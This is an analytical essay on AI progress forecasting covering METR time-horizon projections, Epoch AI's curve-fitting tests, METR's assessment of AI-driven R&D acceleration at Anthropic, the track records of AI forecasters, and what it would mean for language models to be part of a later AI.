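METR's time horizon is the easiest measure to project because its unit, an hour of expert work, means much the same at every level. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. For the threshold, take a working year of 2,000 hours. The number of doublings between the two is

$$\log_2\frac{2000}{12}\approx 7.4$$

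and multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait.

| Doubling time | Basis | Wait for 7.4 doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 days | Between METR's estimates for models since 2024 and since 2023 | 2.1 years | March 2028 |
| 129 days | About METR's estimate for models since 2023 | 2.6 years | September 2028 |
| 212 days | The seven months in METR's original paper, for models since 2019 | 4.3 years | May 2030 |

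The first and last dates are more than two years apart only because they come from treating different amounts of the past as typical.

The starting point matters less. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd gives 14 hours for the same model, which would make the dates three to seven weeks earlier. Requiring an 80% success rate has a larger effect. Todd puts the model's 80% horizon at one hour, and going from one hour to 2,000 takes 11 doublings. At the middle rate, that moves the date from September 2028 to December 2029, and a model at that level would still fail one year-long task in five.

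### Why a working year is the wrong finish line for parity

A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled professional a year of work, if those tasks resemble METR's. METR doesn't time the best reasoners in a field, so its measure doesn't show how a model compares with them, however many times the horizon doubles.

AI may also pass the threshold in one kind of work long before it does in another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, as of March 1, the 50% horizon for large software jobs that are easy to check was somewhere between a month and several years, assuming a good harness and a budget similar to what a human would cost. One example is a C compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, which Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. The upper part of that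 range exceeds 2,000 hours, but the paper estimates that the horizon at 90% reliability is much lower, and writing a compiler doesn't show that AI reasons as well as the best humans.

Mathematics has the opposite mismatch, because AI proved theorems this autumn that had defeated the best mathematicians, about two years before the middle date in the table. The table gives dates for when AI will succeed half the time at checkable work that takes a competent programmer a year, which is a different question from when AI will match the best human reasoning.

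### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The table also assumes that the doubling time stays fixed. A small drift in it would be hard to detect at first but would matter a lot later. At 129 days, the horizon doubles 2.83 times a year. Suppose that number gradually rises or falls by one each year. After six months, both paths are still within 10% of the steady one, while METR's uncertainty about a single model can span a factor of four. But on the rising path the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in January 2028, while on the falling path growth stops in late 2028 at about 190 hours.

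In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which kind of curve predicts best by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | $y=a+bt$ | A constant pace |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new pace when reasoning models arrive |
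| Line with at most one break | The data decide whether and where it bends | One change of pace |
| Line with a logarithmic term | $y=a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | $y=a+bt+ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | $y=a+b(t+t_0)^p$ | Acceleration set by $p$ |
| Exponential | $y=a+be^{ct}$ | The pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | $y=a+b/(t_0-t)$ | An infinite score at a finite date |

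For the time horizon, $y$ is a logarithm, so the straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the exponential means each doubling takes less time than the last.

A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit old data better, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data not used to fit them. For the time horizon, it first fitted each curve to models released up to a cutoff in January 2024 and compared the predictions with later models. It then added those models one at a time, refitting the curves each time, up to the present. The main score was the average error on models released within six months of each cutoff. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases.

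Progress on three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single line from 2023 onward. Across these three, the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Its longest test also looked only 12 months ahead, while the working-year projection must look at least two years ahead.

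On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that benchmark's restricted setting. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect, so this result is weak evidence that the pace didn't change.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI itself warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. The best human reasoning includes choosing a research question worth a year of work, and nobody has a comparable trend line for that.

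### An S-curve that later models broke

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that levelling off fits METR's data at least as well as steady doubling. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

$$h(d)=\frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)}}$$

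Here $h$ is the horizon, $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The curve starts almost exponential, gains the most hours per month at its turning point, where it reaches half its ceiling, and then flattens. METR had also tried an S-curve and put the turning point far in the future, while Ge and colleagues put it on June 6, 2025.

Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They minimised the error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised the error in its logarithm. If we square errors in minutes, missing a two-hour horizon by 30 minutes counts 900 times as much as missing a two-minute horizon by one minute, although the second miss is proportionally twice as large. The S-curve therefore depends mostly on the last few models.

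We can check the simple S-curve forecast against models released since. Ge and colleagues don't state the curve's ceiling in their text, but it must be twice the height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, and METR first measured its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 has a ceiling below about 4.6 hours. METR later changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 7 hours. The forecast failed the month the paper appeared, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring.

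Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies the ability of the base model, $b$, by a factor for reasoning, $r$, each with its own S-curve:

$$h(d)=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\bigr)$$

The estimated turning points are November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. Each S-curve can at most double after its turning point, so the horizon could grow less than fourfold after June 2026, which is fewer than two of the doublings still needed to reach a working year.

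METR's original chart cannot test this, because its last point is Claude Mythos in May, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes. Other measures so far count against it. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 162 in April to 166 in the autumn, and OpenAI's loss record shows base models improving faster in 2026, when they should have been levelling off. But five months is a short test, and a curve just past its turning point is still climbing quickly.

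Ge and colleagues say that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also prove that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points gives rapid growth until the last curve turns, then a plateau. A long exponential trend could therefore be a series of one-off gains that happened to come at regular intervals. Projecting it forward assumes that the next gain will come on schedule too, and whether it will depends on what causes the gains.

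### Compute, algorithms and reinforcement learning

More computing power for training is the most straightforward cause, and we can use its price to estimate how long it can keep growing. Todd reports that the price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, if the compute used in the largest training runs triples every year, their cost grows by a factor of $3\times 0.7=2.1$ a year, or about 40 over five years. Companies can afford that for a while, but not for decades. The price can also rise, and Todd noted in the spring that it had just gone up 30% in four months.

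A company can also bring progress forward with one unusually large training run. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, Todd saw about six months of progress in two months when Mythos Preview appeared. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that, if so, the jump may be temporary, and progress may slow again as compute returns to its trend. In that case, anyone who projected from the two newest models that month would have assumed a rate that no company could sustain.

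Better algorithms and data let a company get more from the same compute. These gains come from many separate discoveries, so they are less likely to stop all at once, but each one takes research.

Reinforcement learning is the best candidate for a one-off gain. Expanding it added little to total training compute at first because it was a tiny share of the total. Suppose a company uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 100 to only 109. The next tenfold increase raises it to 199, and the one after that to 1,099. If each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, progress should be very fast for the first two steps, then slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the compute budget, because the total budget limits further increases.

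The capability indices show no such slowdown in 2026. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or something else took over from it. AI models are an obvious candidate, because they have been doing more and more of the research at the companies that build them. In the spring, Todd thought their contribution was too small to explain Mythos and considered a fluke or unusually high compute more plausible.

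### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks from August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment beyond free use of the models.

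METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the capability index and included models that Anthropic had not released and METR had not tried itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each of these models by the day it became available to most employees. METR then compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with that from March 2024 to October 2025.

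| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It suggests that the estimate is lower when all developers are included either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would be the same problem as in OpenAI's loss record, where a slow start made the later improvement look more dramatic.

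In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that progress can't be read as a single step up at Mythos with no other change of pace once unreleased internal models are included, though the public models alone could be read that way. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Applied to the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, this gives

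$$1+0.8\times 0.9\approx 1.7$$

which is also how much Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take AI to be speeding up progress.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say that the redactions mattered, and did. Readers therefore have a measured speed-up with a wide interval and a trusted evaluator's judgment about its cause.

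Anthropic's public statement about the speed-up from AI was on the low side. Brinsa reports that the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from an indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

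If the speed-up also applied to time horizons, the middle date in the first table would move from September 2028 to December 2027 at 1.4 times the old pace, or to June 2027 at 1.9 times. The main uncertainty in the projection would then be how fast the pace is changing.

### From a doubled pace to an explosion

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger effect on the researchers. (Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.) Cotra reasons backwards from the result in three steps.

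Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour $L$ and experiment compute $K$ matter equally, the rate of progress in efficiency is

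$$g\propto L^{1/2}K^{1/2}$$

With $K$ on its old path, making $g$ two to three times larger requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra ends up with a factor of roughly 10, and compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar factor of about 12.

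Such reports deserve some suspicion. Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic's researchers put their gain from Mythos at about 4 times, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated 1.6. An experiment would be better evidence, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those who used Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the gain over an older model, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the pilot tested only a single task with an exact score.

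Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. Better models speed up the researchers, who build better models sooner, and what Cotra calls the "naive" extrapolation is superintelligence within a year. A simplified example shows how much depends on one unknown number. Suppose research runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time researchers make as much progress as two years at the old pace would have produced. The next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months, and all the later ones happen within two years of the start.

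If ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling of the pace requires twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling takes a year. That is extremely fast but not an explosion. If each doubling requires three times as much progress as the one before, the doublings take 1 year, 1.5 years and 2.25 years, and the acceleration fades. The evidence from Anthropic covers about one doubling of the pace, which looks the same in all three cases.

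Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also examines whether feedback would outweigh the forces against it. It starts by assuming systems that can fully automate AI research, which would let a company run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Current systems cannot fully automate that research. Anthropic says current trends could lead to an AI that designs its own successor, but that this is not inevitable.

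### Experiments, chips and work that is hard to check

Cotra's formula lets extra labour make up for limited compute indefinitely, which may be too generous. Suppose a research project takes five days of thinking and coding and five days of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 days, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. Cotra's square-root formula gives a speed-up of 3.2 times for the same tenfold gain in labour. The real speed-up is probably somewhere between the two, since AI can also reduce the waiting by designing smaller experiments and dropping hopeless ones early.

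More chips would ease the limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. (Research compute is for testing ideas and is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as the cause.) Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

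$$L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives a rough estimate of 44% for AI's share, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. The acceleration is just as large, but it depends more on buying chips, so a shortage of chips or money would slow the feedback even if the models kept improving.

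*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against a sudden stop in 2027. However, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, as Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at the time spent waiting for experiments or, if so, what it found.

AI's limits may last longest on work that is hard to check. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". This is consistent with the poor results in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, and with the capability trends, where the measured acceleration is mostly in mathematics and code.

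An agent can find out within minutes whether a script runs faster, and try again if it doesn't. Finding out whether a new training method still helps in the largest models can take a full-sized training run. A company can afford only a few of those, so someone has to judge in advance which ideas to test. Until AI is good at that judgement, producing ten times as many ideas will mostly lengthen the queue for the same few runs. If AI becomes good at it, that will remove a bottleneck and supply some of the missing evidence for parity with the best human researchers.

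## What forecasters expect, and how accurate they have been

No trend line shows when AI will get good at that kind of judgement, so any date for it is partly opinion. People have been publishing predictions about AI since the 1950s, and the early ones were mostly inaccurate.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", provided the rules let it compete. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Both quotations are in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website. According to the same site, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers to have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

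A collection of failed AI forecasts suggests what to check before trusting another: what event it names, who made it, what they stand to gain, and how accurate their earlier forecasts were. The collection can't show how often AI forecasters are right. Simon and Newell named a clear event in 1958, and they knew the subject as well as anyone. But they were judging the prospects of their own field, which was too young for anyone in it to have a track record.

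Track records are still the weak point of these forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) criticize the field for lacking forecasts with known outcomes that could be used to test calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

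In the best-known surveys of AI researchers, the forecasts depend heavily on how the event is worded. AI Impacts ran these surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 2,778 researchers took part in the last one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes two versions of the main question. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year in which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability.

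| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A job is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possible reason is that the occupations group first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which could easily make full automation seem further away.

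Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, researchers asked for the year when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do "every task" put it 17 years away. Those asked for the probability by fixed years reached 50% only after 34 years. The same survey can therefore support a headline of 2040, 2057 or 2116 for nearly the same event. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* recommends giving a range that covers both tasks and occupations, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the uncertainty more honestly than a single year, but it is too wide to show whether the event will happen soon.

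### Forecasts made in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a newer source, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). In April and May 2026 it asked about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

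In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

This does not mean that experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, because the 2050 figure leaves out the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. Putting the two answers together gives roughly

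$$P(\text{AGI by 2050})\approx 0.8\times 0.5=0.4$$

The same calculation gives 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (Multiplying the medians of two questions is only approximate, since different people may be at the median of each.)

The panellists were also predicting what the panel itself will think. The Forecasting Research Institute had already run into trouble with a similar question in 2025. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of that scenario. But someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

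Metaculus forecasts put AGI much earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that these forecasts, which depend on specific tests, had shortened from about 50 years to about five by 2025, even for a version of AGI that includes robotics. At Davos in January, Kahn found that most heads of AI companies expect AGI even sooner.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
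| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Mixed, since the panel includes industry leaders and economists |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 | None obvious |
| Metaculus | 2025 | AGI, by specific tests | About 2030 | Their scores on the site |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | AI with every human cognitive ability | 50% "within the decade", or five to ten years | Runs Google DeepMind |
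| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields | Within two years | Runs Anthropic |
| Yann LeCun | January 2026 | Human-level intelligence from language models | Never | Founded a company to build an alternative |

None of these is quite a forecast of when AI will match the best human reasoning. LEAP compares AI with a professional who only has to be in the top tenth of the occupation, though a footnote to the institute's post gives a much stricter definition, which requires beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. Amodei's event is closer to the parity claim but covers only research. Hassabis's definition is stricter than the claim requires. He has sounded more optimistic since January, and said at MIT on December 3, 2026, that AGI may be only a few years away.

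Company leaders have a reason to give early dates, since investors pay for expected progress. LeCun has the opposite incentive, because his new company, AMI Labs, has more to offer if language models are a dead end. These incentives don't make either forecast wrong, but they are a reason to want other evidence. Readers can't simply defer to the independent groups instead. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five types of expert and finds that all have shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable.

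### Why some people expect a longer wait

Hassabis said at Davos that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, and listed learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. LeCun thinks that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions well enough to plan, and that AI needs a different design to do so. Both may be right about architecture, but over the winter arguments like theirs were a poor basis for predicting what AI would be able to do next.

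In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought they would take another decade to work. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that many people in the industry then believed AI could not do significant jobs without continual learning, a hundredfold gain in reliability, or a major change of architecture. Two months later, programmers were leaving whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, and Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind. Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning or world models that would explain the change. As far as he could tell, more training had made each step reliable enough for agents to complete long tasks.

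That is strong evidence against the claim that agents would be useless until somebody solved continual learning. It is much weaker evidence that AI can equal the best humans without it, because those agents mostly did well-specified programming. Wiblin still expects messy work to lag, possibly by many years, and he also has a good objection to METR's time horizons. In some cases, somebody who knows the code well might need only a tenth of the time that METR's newcomers take, so a 12-hour horizon would be only 1.2 hours when measured against an insider. But a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. This objection therefore supports delaying a forecast by about a year, while the gap between clean and messy work could justify a much longer delay.

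### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 24. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is a poor measure of reasoning, but unlike a benchmark score, it doesn't rise when test questions leak into the training data.

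Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, but some were still far too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

One cause was that Todd had hedged between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. Another was treating a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, when it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model scores 2% and its successors gain one unit of ability every four months, on the scale that capability indices use. Over two years they score 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75% and 89%. A straight line drawn through the first few scores would wrongly suggest that high scores were still years away.

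The expert panel made a similar mistake about difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

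AI's progress in mathematics surprised people the most. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those with a Millennium Prize, and their median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of something like this by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

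Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the speed they had expected. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. We can compare errors in both directions by dividing the actual wait by the expected wait. A result above 1 means the forecaster expected the event too early.

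| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| A year of progress in *AI 2027* (2025) | 12 months | 16 to 18 months | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| A near-perfect FrontierMath score (Todd, August 2025) | About 5 years | 13 months | 0.2 |
| A famous unsolved maths problem (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 29 years | 21 months | 0.06 |

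The last row is a little unfair, because a forecast with a median of 2054 allows for earlier dates, and one early event can't refute it. Still, an aggressive scenario that many people dismissed as hype came closer to what happened than either slow forecast.

The scoring method also affects how accurate company leaders appear. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled forecasts as missed, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Five forecasts chosen for being high-profile are a poor sample, and this scoring treats a prediction that comes true a few weeks late the same as one that never does. The agents Altman predicted did start handling whole software projects in December 2025.

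Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Applied to Amodei's two-year forecast for Nobel-level research, the rule would give a range of January 2028 to January 2032. However, nobody has tested the rule over such a long period or knows whether it works as well for research as it does for products.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

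On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence how long METR's longest measured 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The longest measured at the time was about five hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, Cotra had raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the same blog.

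The higher starting point explains only part of that jump. Going from five hours to 24 in the 13 months after Opus 4.5's release requires a doubling about every six months. At that pace, 12 hours in February would become about 44 by December. Reaching 100 requires a doubling every three and a half months, so Cotra had also come to expect a faster rate.

The new measurement was weak evidence for that, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's other reasons were that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and that agents had written a web browser and a compiler. Cotra also warned that METR might struggle to make tasks hard enough to measure such horizons. That soon happened, so the January forecast was much easier to score than the one that replaced it.

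Cotra had also made ten predictions without numbers. In each of five areas, Cotra chose one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing in 2026 and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten by the end of the year:

$$5\times 0.8+5\times 0.2=5$$

According to Planned Obsolescence, AI had managed or probably managed three of the easier tasks by August 13: finishing a Pokémon game, solving the hardest Olympiad problem and making a basic visual novel. It was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party, and nobody had found a convincing four-minute film made by AI. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably managed one, a mathematics paper good enough for a top journal. AI had produced the mathematics, but several people doubted that an agent could explain it well enough to write the paper.

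Cotra concluded that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics about on track. The number of tasks completed supports this less clearly. With about 60% of the time gone, AI had managed three or four tasks, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have expected about three by then and five by the end. Ten predictions are too few to show whether the forecasts were accurate or moderately too slow.

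### Whether recent underestimates justify earlier dates

Forecasters have recently been too slow, but they may be wrong to bring all their dates forward, because the direction of the error has changed before. Researchers in later surveys put 15 of 18 tasks from AI Impacts' 2016 survey further into the future. The public's position relative to experts has also reversed. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes an older survey in which Americans gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2026, much sooner than experts did at the time. In Todd's review, by contrast, the public is among the groups that expect advanced AI latest.

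The available records are also biased. A prediction that AI will do something by a certain year can fail only by being too early, so a list of failed predictions contains only overestimates. Reviews that come before the deadline have the opposite bias. If half of a set of year-end forecasts are too low and half are too high, a review in October may find that AI has already beaten many of the low ones, but it can't yet show that any of the high ones are wrong. For example, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high, but a review that October couldn't count it as wrong.

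This bias can't explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, so a good part of the underestimate is real. It is harder to tell how far the underestimate extends to other kinds of work. Cotra chose the ten milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which made them easier for AI than most real work, so she did not automatically raise the forecasts for more extreme events. FrontierMath has an answer key, and software scores most of METR's tasks. Forecasters are seldom asked when AI will be good at choosing research problems, because there is no agreed way to judge this. Todd points out that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

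A forecaster can still learn something about the unscored skills from the scored ones, at a discount. Say someone expected AI to acquire good research judgement in 12 years, and then saw easily checked milestones arrive 1.4 times as fast as predicted. If the same causes drive both, the wait falls to

$$\frac{12}{1.4}\approx 8.6\text{ years}$$

If they are unrelated, it stays at 12 years. Someone who gives the two possibilities equal weight should move to about 10.

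How much to adjust a forecast also depends on who made it. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards, so moving Todd's current dates earlier because of those mistakes would correct for them twice.

LEAP's experts may still need to revise their forecasts. This spring their median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon was 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030, which implies a doubling time of about three years. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The horizon would reach 8 hours by early 2027 if it doubled every seven months from there, which is METR's original estimate and its slowest. This is a strong reason to bring forward the panel's time-horizon forecast, but a weaker reason to bring forward its 2050 forecast for AGI, because the panel's definition of AGI covers every desk job, including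 the parts that no software can score.

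## What it would mean for a language model to be a subset of a later AI

Waiting won't settle whether language models became a subset of a later AI unless people first agree on what a language model is and what would count as containing one. Without that agreement, both sides could cite the same machine as proof. Disagreements about when AI will reach some level are different, because people can usually settle them by waiting.

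### Where the language model ends

Suppose the best AI in 2035 is a new kind of network. It doesn't use attention, the central operation in the transformer design behind today's language models. Its developers trained it from scratch on video and text. It answers in text, one token at a time, and runs code in the same kind of interpreter that agents use now. Whether it contains a language model depends on what counts as a language model.

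| What "language model" means | Is it part of the 2035 machine? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that predicts text | Yes | The machine gives a probability to each possible next token |
| The transformer design | No | The machine has no attention layers |
| A particular trained network, such as GPT-6.2 Astra | No | The machine's training started from random parameters |
| A whole product, with its harness and tools | Partly | The code interpreter survived, but the network did not |

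The top row's version of the subset claim is too easy to satisfy. Any machine that writes text with some randomness has a probability for each possible next token, so only an AI that never used language would be a counterexample.

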